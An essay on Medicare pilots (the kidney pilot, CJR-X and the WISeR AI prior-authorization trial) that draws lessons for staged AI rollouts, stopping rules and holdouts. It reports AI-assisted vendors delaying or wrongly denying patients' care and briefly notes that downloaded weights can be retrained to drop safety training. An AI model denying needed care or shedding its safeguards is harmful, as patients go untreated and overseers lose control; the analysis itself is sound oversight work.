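| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 12, 2025 | CMS announces that it will end the kidney pilot and three others early |
| July 2, 2025 | CMS publishes the proposed rule |
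| August 2025 | CMS publishes the third evaluation, with data to the end of 2023 |
| August 29, 2025 | The period for public comments closes |
| November 2025 | CMS publishes the final rule |
| December 31, 2025 | The pilot ends, 18 months before its planned end on June 30, 2027 |

In its final rule, CMS (2025) said it was ending the pilot mainly because the pilot had not increased home dialysis, the transplant waiting list or transplants from living donors, and had cost Medicare a net $99 million. CMS had expected to save money because many clinics would miss their targets. But home dialysis grew faster than expected, so Medicare paid bonuses for growth that would have happened without the pilot.

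CMS also cited its voluntary kidney pilot. In 2022, the pilot had raised the use of peritoneal dialysis, the main kind of home dialysis, by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on which participants were counted. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the lottery because the pilot's participants had volunteered.

Saving money was a poor reason for stopping early. In March, CMS (2025) had announced that ending the four pilots would save almost $750 million, but the American College of Radiology (2025) noted that the agency did not identify where the savings would come from. CMS estimated in the final rule that ending the kidney pilot 18 months early would save about $1 million.

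The better reason was that the evaluators had already answered the main question. They had ruled out an effect on home dialysis of much more than half a percentage point, and another 18 months of data would probably not have changed that. Stopping early did lose some information. The bonuses and penalties grew over the course of the pilot, so the largest ones never took effect. In its stated reasons, CMS also didn't mention the unexplained rise in transplants from deceased donors, which more data could have helped to confirm or dismiss. CMS plans a fourth evaluation, covering 2021 to 2025.

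CMS unfortunately announced its decision before the third evaluation came out. Its March fact sheet cited published evaluation reports, the latest of which covered data only to the end of 2022. The proposed rule, CMS's *Medicare Program; End-Stage Renal Disease Prospective Payment System* (2025), also preceded the third evaluation. That evaluation supported the decision, but if it had shown a benefit, CMS would have had to reverse a public announcement. An AI developer that advertises a general release date before its first stage has finished puts itself under similar pressure to widen the rollout even if the results are bad.

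The comments that CMS summarized all supported ending the pilot, though a few asked the agency to keep promoting home dialysis in other ways. Some commenters wanted CMS to cancel the last round of bonuses and penalties because regional shortages after Hurricane Helene might have hurt clinics' scores. In the fall of 2024, the storm damaged a factory that made about 60% of the country's intravenous fluids and peritoneal dialysis solutions, and the factory's owner stopped supplying new home patients for a time. CMS found no significant drop in home dialysis in the last three months of 2024 and kept the round.

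### Harm, futility and policy

Organizers can stop a test because it is doing harm, because more data would be unlikely to change the answer (statisticians call this futility), or because their priorities have changed. The kidney pilot was mostly a case of futility. Primary Care First, a voluntary pilot for primary care practices that also ended in 2025, was probably another. In its first two years it did not reduce hospital stays and raised spending by about 1%, according to Health IT Answers' *CMMI Model Reports and Findings*.

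CMS ended the other two pilots more for policy reasons. Making Care Primary began in 2024 and was due to run until 2034, so CMS ended it before it could have produced much evidence. CMS said it wanted different approaches to primary care that would save money. Maryland's pilot on total health spending was due to end in 2026 anyway, and the state was moving to a broader one. CMS also dropped two drug pilots that had not started, after the president rescinded the executive order behind them. It did not cite harm to patients in any of these cases.

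CMS can also change a pilot and let it continue. It did this with ACO REACH, in which groups of doctors and hospitals take responsibility for patients' costs. After an evaluation found higher net spending, CMS changed the payment formula. Net spending had also risen in the kidney pilot, but ACO REACH had reduced spending before bonuses and had good results on quality.

In Medicare Health Support, an earlier program that began in 2005, private companies coached people with heart failure or diabetes, mostly by telephone. Congress had allowed a wider second phase only if the first met targets for quality, satisfaction and savings, so stopping the expansion did not require proof of harm. CMS randomly assigned about 240,000 people to be offered the coaching or to a control group. The coaching did not reduce hospital admissions, Medicare paid about $400 million in fees without demonstrable savings,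 and the second phase never began.

Stopping for futility needs more care in an AI rollout. Suppose half the comparison group adopts a rival's product, so the stage can no longer detect the harm it was designed to find. The developer may reasonably end the study, but it has no new grounds for a wider release because it has learned nothing about the system's safety. It should publish which of the three reasons for stopping applied, since "we ended the trial early" could mean any of them.

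### Two pilots that CMS widened

The home health pilot is the clearest success. CMS randomly chose nine states and required home health agencies there to join a program that tied their payments to quality. Medicare saved $949 million from 2016 to 2020, according to GAO, and CMS extended the program nationwide in 2022.

In July 2026, CMS (2026) announced a national version of CJR, the joint-replacement pilot. The new version, CJR-X, will be compulsory for most hospitals. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that CMS moved the start from October 2027 to January 2028 after those affected raised concerns.

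The evidence is weaker than the "strong evidence of cost savings" described in CMS's fact sheet (CMS, 2026). In the latest estimate, from the Chief Actuary's memo *Certification of Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Expansion* (Spitalnic, 2026), spending per operation fell by 3.4% (p = 0.12) at the hospitals that had to stay in the pilot. These hospitals had unusually high costs to begin with, so the actuaries reweighted the data to represent the whole country, which shrank the estimate to 1.6% (p = 0.47).

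A rough calculation shows how far this is from the actuaries' usual standard. With no other evidence, a 3.4% fall with a p-value of 0.12 would mean about a 94% chance that spending had really fallen. The chance would be about 76% for the national estimate.

The price formula makes up the difference. CMS will set each hospital's target up to 2% below expected spending, depending on the hospital's quality score. Even if hospitals don't change their care, the actuaries expect them to owe Medicare an average of 0.6% of spending, after allowing for limits on gains and losses. The actuaries also reviewed earlier voluntary pilots, in which spending on joint replacements fell, before counting bonuses. Spitalnic concluded that CJR-X was unlikely to raise the cost of care and would reduce Medicare's overall spending.

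CMS ended the kidney pilot partly for "a lack of statistically significant results" and expanded CJR without a significant result in the latest data. The two decisions are compatible because the legal test is what officials expect, and the law does not mention statistical significance. But the CJR decision depends heavily on a forecast, and joint replacement surgery has changed since the pilot began. By 2024, 86% of knee replacements were done without a hospital admission, which leaves less spending on nursing facilities to cut. The certification lapses if CMS changes the payment terms that Spitalnic describes or if new evidence would alter the actuaries' assumptions.

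### Looking at the data more than once

A cautious AI developer will want to check its data every day, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the system has no effect and the developer tests at the 5% level each time, with equal amounts of new data between checks, the probability of at least one false alarm grows as follows.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
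|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five separate studies would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Five looks at the same study have a lower chance because each look includes the data from earlier ones. A developer that keeps looking indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

Group-sequential tests solve this by setting a higher threshold at each look than a single test would use, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The table gives the thresholds for two common versions with five looks, measured in standard errors from zero.

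| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look at the data, which makes stopping early easier. O'Brien and Fleming's method makes stopping early very hard, but its threshold at the last look is almost the same as it would be if the data were analysed only once. Both methods require planning the number of looks in advance, though later refinements allow the dates to shift.

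Always-valid tests let the developer look whenever it likes. One kind works like a fair bet. Suppose a developer randomly gives half its users a new system and watches for a harm that it fears is 1.5 times as common with the system as without it. If the system has no effect, each new case is equally likely to come from either group. If the fear is right, 60% of cases will come from the group with the system. The developer starts with a score of 1 and updates it with every case:

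case in the group with the system: score × (0.6 ÷ 0.5) = score × 1.2

case in the comparison group: score × (0.4 ÷ 0.5) = score × 0.8

If the system has no effect, gains and losses balance on average, and the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the score as often as it likes and stop as soon as the score reaches 20, with that 5% as the upper limit on the false alarm rate. If the harm is 1.5 times as common, the score will take about 150 cases on average to reach 20. This version assumes that cases are independent, so a rollout by area needs a version that allows for differences between areas.

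### Why pausing should take less evidence than widening

Like the usual 5% level, these thresholds suit trials of benefits better than searches for harm. Suppose a rollout's estimate of the rise in fraud will have a standard error of 2% after five looks. At the first look, with a fifth of the data, the standard error is about 4.5%. Under the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, the developer would do nothing at that look unless the estimated rise exceeded 20%. With a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, it would pause at about 7%.

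How much evidence a pause should require depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the system is harmful. Pausing is the better choice if

*p* × cost of continuing with a harmful system > (1 − *p*) × cost of pausing a harmless one

If continuing a harmful rollout would be nine times as bad as pausing a harmless one, the developer should pause once the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds 10%. Requiring 95% certainty of harm would make sense only if a needless pause were 19 times as bad as continuing a harmful rollout, which is hard to imagine for a pause of a few weeks.

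Widening is harder to undo, so the developer should first have to pass a non-inferiority test.

A low threshold for pausing will cause false alarms, and staff who have seen several may start to ignore them. The estimate of harm at the time of a pause will also tend to be too high, because the developer pauses when the numbers happen to look bad. After pausing, the developer should therefore check the result with new data before drawing a final conclusion.

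### A sample rule

The following rule is for an AI agent that might increase fraud. The country has 200 areas, which receive the agent in random order. The numbers are invented. The calculations assume that changes in fraud complaints vary between areas with a standard deviation of 10% in every stage, and that the agent has the same effect everywhere.

| Stage | Areas with the agent | Data needed | Widen only if any rise in fraud is below | Chance that a harmless agent passes | Chance that an agent raising fraud by 5% passes |
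|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 months | 10% | 92% | 46% |
| 2 | 100 | 6 months | 5% | 97% | 5% |
| 3 | 160, with 40 as a holdout | 12 months | 5% | 88% | 5% |

1. The developer tests for harm three times in each stage, after a third, two-thirds and all of the data have arrived. It pauses if the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for the change in fraud is above zero.
2. It also pauses after any single event that investigators trace to the agent and that killed someone, could easily have done so, or broke into another organization's systems. No statistical test is necessary.
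3. During a pause, no new users get the agent. If the harm is severe, everyone goes back to the previous version. Otherwise the developer withdraws the agent from half the treated areas, chosen by lot, to see whether fraud falls there.
4. The developer widens the rollout only at the end of a stage, and only if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin in the table.
5. The developer's duty staff can pause the rollout on their own authority. Restarting or widening it requires the consent of an outside board, which includes a statistician, a fraud investigator and someone who represents people who don't use the agent. The developer can't replace board members during a stage.
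6. The developer publishes the rule before stage 1 and the results after every stage, with the reason for any early end.

The first margin is loose because ten areas can't support a tighter one. An agent that raises fraud by 5% will pass stage 1 nearly half the time, so stage 2 must still test for harm, with as many areas waiting as treated. The three looks would pause a harmless agent in about one stage in ten. Testing several harms this way would pause harmless agents more often, which is another reason to keep the list of main harms short.

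The fifth clause adopts the Medicare requirement that two officials agree, but only for widening a rollout. Requiring two signatures for a pause would slow the one decision that may need to be made overnight.

Before each stage, the developer should also list the effects that would remain if it withdrew the agent. The developer can cut off access to a hosted system within hours, but a company that has rebuilt its customer service around the agent might need months to go back, particularly if it has laid off the people who did the work. Stolen savings may never be recovered, and faulty code can stay in use for years. The more effects would remain, the stronger the evidence the developer should require before the next stage.

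### When the data arrive late

Suppose each area normally has 1,000 fraud complaints a year and police records take three months to arrive. If the agent raises fraud by 10% in stage 2, it causes about 830 extra complaints a month across the 100 treated areas. About 2,500 extra complaints will have happened before the first of them appears in the records.

The table therefore counts months of data, not calendar months. With a three-month lag, six months of data take nine months to collect. A developer that widened the rollout after six calendar months would have only three months of data while believing it had six.

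Banks' daily counts of disputed payments are incomplete but available quickly, so the developer can use them to decide whether to pause, and wait for the slower but more complete police records before deciding whether to widen. With a 20-month lag like the kidney pilot's, the rule would fail because the developer would probably have replaced the agent before getting results from the first stage.

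### When the developer replaces the system

How much of the evidence still applies after an update depends partly on what counts as a new version. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that analyze studies, counts every edited prompt, upgraded tool or changed threshold as a new version, as well as any update a provider makes to a hosted model without changing its name. A rollout that had to restart after each of these changes might never finish.

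*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) describes a way to reuse results from a randomized trial when a developer updates software that alerts doctors to patients at risk. For patients on whom the tested version and the new one give the same output, the trial provides evidence about the new version. Doctors may respond differently to an alert from software they trust more, so the method assumes that, for the same output, a more accurate version does at least as well. If the new version alerts doctors to patients whom no tested version flagged, the trial provides no evidence about the result, so the method calculates a range from the best and worst possible outcomes.

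For a chatbot, the range could be very wide. Suppose the old and new versions respond in the same way in 90% of risky conversations, and 2% of those conversations end in harm. Nothing is known about the other 10%. Then the new version's overall rate of harm could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0% = 1.8%

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

In practice, a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so even 90% agreement would require a generous definition of "the same way".

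A better test score doesn't show that a new version will lead to better outcomes. Chen and Oberst simulated two new versions of the alert software. Under their assumptions, the first is more accurate (right about 63% of patients, against 48% for the second), but fewer patients survive with it (48%, against 71%). This is because the first version alerts doctors to obvious cases they are already watching, while the second finds patients for whom an alert makes a difference.

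*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reuse trial results for patients whom both the old and new versions of a model flag as high-risk, and to recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new version flags. In a simulated series of breast cancer screening trials, this cut the number of new patients by 46.6%. The reduction depends on how the model changed. Two breast cancer models trained to predict the same outcome overlapped on 46.6% of the highest-risk scans, but a model trained to assess breast density overlapped with the newer of the two on only 2.5%. The method also requires similar patients, the same outcome measures and doctors who follow the software's advice in the same way. Few of these conditions would hold for a general-purpose agent whose users keep finding new uses for it.

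An AI developer can still use two of these ideas. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several versions in one trial, which shows how much the differences between versions matter and lets researchers check some of the method's assumptions. The developer could likewise randomly assign two versions among the treated areas. It can also decide in advance which changes return the rollout to the previous stage, much as the CJR-X certification depends on a stated set of payment terms. These could include a new underlying model, access to new tools or weaker safeguards, but not a spelling correction in the agent's instructions.

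A holdout still shows the combined effect of all the updates, but if the holdout uses an older version, the developer has to keep that version running. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) notes that providers keep most of their older models available but have withdrawn some.

### When the developer releases the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't take them back, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. Clauses 1 to 3 of the sample rule then have no effect. The comparison group is also lost, because people in every area can download the model on the same day.

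The developer therefore has to finish the staged rollout on a hosted model before it publishes the weights. Even then, the results may understate the risk, because a hosted model usually has filters and monitoring around it, and people who download the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to ignore its safety training. A hosted rollout can still provide evidence about ordinary use, such as whether students learn less. For misuse, the developer needs tests in which experts try to do harm with the unprotected model, and it should judge the results knowing that it can't recall the weights once they are published.

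### What delay costs

The main objection to staged rollouts is that people lose the system's benefits while they wait. In the malaria pilot, the comparison areas probably had about 800 deaths that earlier vaccination would have prevented. Delaying an AI system that speeds up diagnosis or tutors children well could do similar harm.

Whether to delay a full release depends on how likely harm is and how long it would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a system is worth $1 billion a month if it works as intended, but does $5 billion of net damage a month if it is harmful. The developer can release it to everyone now, or to half the country for six months first.

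If the system is good, the staged release loses half the benefits for six months, or $3 billion. If it is harmful and nobody would discover this for two years without a comparison group, immediate release does $120 billion of damage. The staged release does $15 billion before the developer stops it, so it saves $105 billion. It is the better choice if the probability of harm, *p*, satisfies

105 × *p* > 3 × (1 − *p*)

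which is true for any *p* above about 3%.

If everyone would notice the harm within a month anyway, staging saves only $2.5 billion, and *p* would have to exceed 55%. Comparison groups are therefore worth their cost mainly for harms that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a modest rise in fraud or a slow loss of skills.

The calculation assumes that the stage would detect the harm. If the stage had only a 20% chance of doing so, the expected saving would shrink to about a fifth, and the break-even probability would rise to about 12.5%. A weak study can delay the rollout as long as a strong one while preventing much less harm.

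Losing market position is a more awkward problem, because the developer bears the loss while other people get most of the protection. If a company waits a year and its rivals don't, its customers may leave for products that nobody has tested, and the public may be no safer. The company can reduce the loss by using the lottery only while it is short of computing capacity, when some customers would have to wait anyway, and keeping a small holdout after that. Developers will also accept some delay voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model. But closing half the market for six months is a lot to ask of one company, and a requirement for all developers would be fairer and more effective.

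### What state laws require

No US state has yet gone that far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

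None of these duties involves a comparison group. A developer could publish its framework, report every incident it knew about and pass its audits without estimating how much fraud its system had added. The laws also mainly cover catastrophes, for which comparing areas is of little use.

State laws could make a voluntary rule harder to abandon. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a developer that included its margins and pause thresholds in that framework would have a legal reason to keep to them when a launch was at stake. In Illinois, an auditor could check whether the developer had kept to them.

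## Medicare's six-state trial of AI prior authorization

In January 2026 Medicare began a regional pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). It uses AI for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before a treatment whether it will pay. Private insurers do this routinely, but traditional Medicare had nearly always let doctors treat first and bill afterwards. WISeR covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031.

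Evaluators can compare these six states with the rest of the country, but CMS introduced three things at once: an approval step, AI to help carry it out, and reviewers who earn more when Medicare pays for less. Even a perfect comparison would measure only their combined effect, not how much harm the AI did.

### How the reviews work

The pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or overuse. They include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, fusion of bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS left out emergency care and treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

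*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, found that about 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the treatments in 2024, or 3% of those in traditional Medicare there. Nationally, 86% of such patients were treated for back, neck or joint pain and only 9% received skin substitutes for wounds, but skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the spending. An evaluation of savings will therefore depend mostly on wound patients, even though most of the people the pilot could harm are pain patients.

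A doctor sends a prior authorization request and medical records to a vendor, one of six technology companies that CMS chose. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), software can approve a request without human help, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. The doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can also skip the request, but the vendor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

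Clinician review protects patients only if clinicians are willing to disagree with the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. CMS could publish how often clinicians overrule a recommended denial. If they almost never do, the software may be very accurate or the clinicians may be accepting whatever it suggests, and an independent reviewer would have to recheck the cases to find out which.

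Vendors receive a percentage of the spending they prevent. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists protections against wrongful denials. CMS audits decisions, cuts the pay of inaccurate vendors and can remove the worst. Vendors bear the cost of reviewing resubmitted requests. If a patient or doctor wins an appeal, the vendor isn't paid for the denial or has to repay the money, as CMS's payment rules confirm.

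These protections are weaker than they look. Documents that EFF obtained show that a low quality score reduces a vendor's payments by only 5–10%. If a vendor wrongly denied enough requests to raise its averted spending by 20%, and nobody appealed, it would still earn 8% more after the full 10% penalty (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Appeals are also a poor check because patients can appeal only after having the treatment and submitting a claim, so those who give up after the first denial have no claim to appeal.

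### What CMS has announced about the evaluation

CMS chose the states rather than selecting them at random. Its criteria, set out in CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), partly reflected the needs of evaluation. Regional contractors process Medicare's bills and set some of its coverage rules, and CMS wanted pilot states that shared a contractor with states outside the pilot. It also wanted enough treatments for precise estimates, a geographic spread, and high past spending on the services.

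Comparing states with the same contractor is a good idea because they have the same local coverage rules. But the notice doesn't specify the comparison states, the health outcomes CMS will track or the smallest harm it expects to detect. CMS promises only to "monitor for downstream impacts on quality and outcomes". The request for applications is more specific about vendors, whose performance CMS measures by accuracy, speed, doctors' experience and effects on quality of care. In February 2026, a month after the launch, KFF still listed as an open question how CMS would judge the pilot's success.

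The notice also has no stopping rule specifying what results would make CMS end the whole pilot. CMS can remove a vendor, and the law on Medicare pilots lets it end the pilot at any time.

### Delays and denials

*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, gives the most detailed account of patients' waits. It draws on an April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. Procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks. At the University of Washington's hospitals, vendors took 15 to 20 days on average to answer, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections.

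Cantwell opposes the pilot, hospitals earn money from the procedures, and the survey has no comparison area. The lack of a comparison area matters little for the approval delays. Most of these treatments needed no approval before 2026, so nearly all the time spent waiting for one is due to the pilot. The report gives "before" approval times of one day for urgent requests and three for others, but these match the deadlines it attributes to CMS, so they are probably not measurements. The pilot's role in the rise in total waiting time is less certain, since staff shortages or a busy season could also lengthen waits.

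The report also describes a 78-year-old retired mailman whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. The vendor denied his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. Afterwards he could walk again. His case is good evidence that the pilot prolonged his pain, but it can't show how many others had the same experience or whether patients' health got worse on average.

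CMS's internal records are stronger evidence of delay because the agency and its vendors wrote them to manage the program. EFF sued to obtain them in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. Vendors often missed the three-day deadline, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington, denied more than it approved. Doctors in Ohio wrote that patients cried in pain while they waited.

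*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces over 800 more pages that EFF released in October, including letters from CMS to four of the six vendors. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes several of the letters. The New Jersey vendor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some 23 days old, and the Arizona vendor had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance. The New Jersey vendor took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona vendor blamed technical problems and a late start.

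As Hanson points out, the letters don't prove that anyone lost necessary care. The count of 20,000 denials doesn't either, because some requests may have been for useless treatments and doctors may have resubmitted others successfully. Independent clinicians could settle much of this by rechecking a random sample of denials. With a sample of 400, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points, without a comparison area. CMS already audits vendors' decisions, so it could publish this error rate for each vendor.

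CMS officials attribute many of the early problems to the launch. When asked why WISeR approved a smaller share of requests than private Medicare Advantage plans, the Innovation Center's director said he would expect some variation at the outset. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports his reply and traces some delays to technical failures rather than the AI. The launch may explain the early problems, but the difference in approval rates is weak evidence either way, because Medicare Advantage patients differ from those in traditional Medicare and their doctors have years of practice with such requests.

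*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints from doctors and patients, some of whom call the trial "horrendous." RISE Health's *New report* describes an analysis by a Washington Post research service that found delays across the six states. By mid-2026 the evidence of delay was convincing, but nobody had compared patients in the pilot states with patients elsewhere.

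### The first comparison with other states

Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University published the first such comparison in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted treatments in the six states and in the rest of the country, from two years before the pilot began to six months after. The table shows how much use in the six states differed from what trends elsewhere would predict, as reported in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

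| Treatment | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −21% | −9% | −15% |
| Other targeted treatments | −21% | −18% | −20% |

The researchers also checked treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did, and found no significant change. This supports the view that the approval requirement caused the fall, but the test is fairly weak. CMS had postponed two treatments, deep brain stimulation and a procedure to relieve pressure in the lower spine, which together made up less than 1% of spending on the original list. If the researchers used these two, they may have had too few cases to detect a moderate drop.

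The effect on injections may have shrunk for several reasons. The university suggests that vendors fixed their procedures and doctors learned what the vendors wanted. Some injections may also have moved between quarters. Treatments that a backlog delayed in March would have raised the April count. Doctors who knew the pilot was coming may have treated patients early, in December or before the reviews took effect on January 15. Both would make the first-quarter effect look worse than the lasting one.

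Even a precise estimate of the fall would not show whether it was good or bad. CMS started the pilot to reduce these treatments, so fewer injections could mean less waste or more untreated pain. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), lead author Hannah Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Her co-author Michael Barnett raises another possibility, that doctors will do more paperwork while treating nearly the same patients.

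### What the ambulance pilot measured

Medicare has tested prior authorization before, in a pilot that required ambulance companies to get approval for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency rides, many of which take people with kidney failure to dialysis. CMS later expanded the requirement nationwide and cites the pilot as evidence that prior authorization can be safe. According to CMS, the final evaluation found no adverse effect on quality or access, as measured by emergency care, hospital stays (including those for complications of kidney failure) and deaths.

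Those outcomes made sense for ambulance rides, because a person who misses dialysis for lack of transport can end up in hospital within days, and Medicare's bills would record much of the harm. However, CMS's summary gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell from it how large an increase in deaths or hospital stays the evaluation could rule out.

The same measures would suit WISeR poorly. A patient who waits two months for a spinal injection is unlikely to die or go to hospital because of the delay. More likely harms are pain, trouble walking and greater opioid use. If CMS copied the ambulance evaluation, it could find no rise in hospital stays or deaths even if thousands of people were in avoidable pain.

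The reviewers' incentives were also different. In Medicare's earlier prior-authorization programs, the regional contractors reviewed requests, and Medicare pays them for the cost of reviewing. A safe result with those reviewers is only weak evidence that prior authorization is safe when the reviewers are companies that keep a share of the spending they avert.

CMS's evidence of savings should also be treated with caution. CMS reports that half-yearly spending on five outpatient treatments fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023, after it began requiring approval for them. This 31% fall is a before-and-after figure, and spending would probably have dropped somewhat anyway, because the number of people in traditional Medicare fell by 12% between 2019 and 2024 as patients moved to private plans.

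### Weaknesses in the design

Unlike most Medicare pilots, WISeR doesn't let doctors in its six states opt out of review, so its results don't depend on who volunteers. CMS's plan to exempt doctors whose requests nearly always succeed, called "gold carding", could weaken this advantage. Evaluators should keep exempt doctors in the treated group, because otherwise they would be comparing only the pilot-state doctors with more denials to all doctors elsewhere.

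Because the pilot states were not chosen at random, differences in spending between them and other states have more possible explanations besides the pilot. On January 1, 2026, the day the pilot began, CMS also introduced a flat national price for skin substitutes, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. In 2024 Medicare spent $674 per person on skin substitutes in Oklahoma and $310 nationally, so a 90% cut would save about $607 per person in Oklahoma and $279 nationally. A difference-in-differences analysis in dollars would therefore attribute savings of about $328 per person in Oklahoma to WISeR even if it had no effect. Comparing percentage changes would help, but a flat price also causes larger percentage cuts where prices were higher. It is safest to analyze skin substitutes separately.

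Six treated states are also too few to detect modest harms. With the variation assumed in the earlier fraud example, comparing six states with the other 44 could detect only a change of at least about 12%. The early fall in injections was larger than that, but a 3% rise in opioid prescriptions would probably go unnoticed.

Looking at everyone on Medicare would make harm even harder to detect. Suppose WISeR stops 15% of the targeted patients from getting treatment, and a fifth of those who go without start taking opioids. That would be about 6,200 people, but only 0.1% of the 6.4 million in traditional Medicare in the six states. Evaluators should instead follow people who had a relevant diagnosis, such as back pain, before CMS announced the pilot. They could count new opioid prescriptions in both groups of states and survey samples of patients about pain and walking. It's too late for a baseline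 survey in the first six states, but CMS could run one before it adds any others.

Spillover is a smaller problem here than with online fraud, but patients can still cross state lines for treatment. Someone in Vancouver, Washington, can get an injection in Portland, Oregon, without prior authorization. If evaluators count treatments by clinic, that patient lowers the figure in the pilot state and raises it in the comparison state, although no care has been lost. Counting treatments by where patients lived before the pilot avoids this error. Doctors may also switch to treatments outside the pilot, such as a different kind of spinal injection, so evaluators should track those as well.

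The treatment also differed between states. About a month before the launch, Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Because CMS would not delay, Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, according to records EFF obtained. For as long as it did this, Ohio had the paperwork of prior authorization but no denials. Averaging Ohio with Washington, where the vendor denied most requests, could understate the effect of a working system. Evaluators should publish results by state and record when each vendor changed its software.

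### Who can stop it

CMS's letters show that it could see the problems within weeks. It demanded corrections and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments, but the pilot continued in all six states. A rule written in advance could have protected patients without ending the test. For example, if a vendor missed the three-day deadline for more than a tenth of its requests two weeks in a row, it would have to approve every request until it cleared the backlog. Innovaccer's plan shows that a vendor can do this even with unfinished software. Medicare would lose some savings for a few weeks, but that is a small loss if patients are waiting in pain.

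With no such rule, the argument moved to Congress. The House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to bar spending on WISeR, but the spending law passed in February 2026 omitted the ban. In May 2026 GAO concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching the pilot before it took effect. In June the committee again approved a funding ban. The same month Democrats wrote to CMS asking for more data, as reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

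On July 16 the Senate rejected an attempt to end the pilot in a party-line vote, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The 46 to 50 vote came three months before the first study with comparison states appeared, so senators had to rely on complaints, surveys and CMS's assurances.

The House spending bill then stalled. Hanson reports that WISeR was still running in November 2026 under a stopgap spending law that expires on December 11. The next spending bill could end the pilot before it completes its first year. Democrats, who led the attempt to repeal it, take control of both chambers on January 3. If Congress stops the pilot now, researchers will have good evidence that it caused delays and reduced treatment, but almost none on whether losing those treatments affected patients' health.

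### A lottery among smaller areas

CMS could have exposed about as many patients to the pilot and learned much more. The six states contain 19% of people in traditional Medicare. Drawing 60 of the country's 306 hospital referral regions, the unit CMS used for the kidney pilot, would cover about the same share. The table uses the earlier formula and assumes that changes in each area's outcomes have a standard deviation of 10%, unless noted otherwise.

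| Design | Treated areas | Comparison areas | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six states | 6 | 44 | 12% |
| Regions drawn by lot | 60 | 246 | 4% |
| The same, if regions vary twice as much (20%) | 60 | 246 | 8% |
| AI-assisted review compared with human review | 30 | 30 | 7% |

Smaller areas usually vary more than whole states, so the true figure for 60 regions is probably between 4% and 8%. CMS would assign regions at random within each contractor's territory, so that the treated and comparison regions had the same coverage rules. Some regions cross state lines, and clinics would have to check which rules applied to them. CMS managed the same complication in the kidney pilot.

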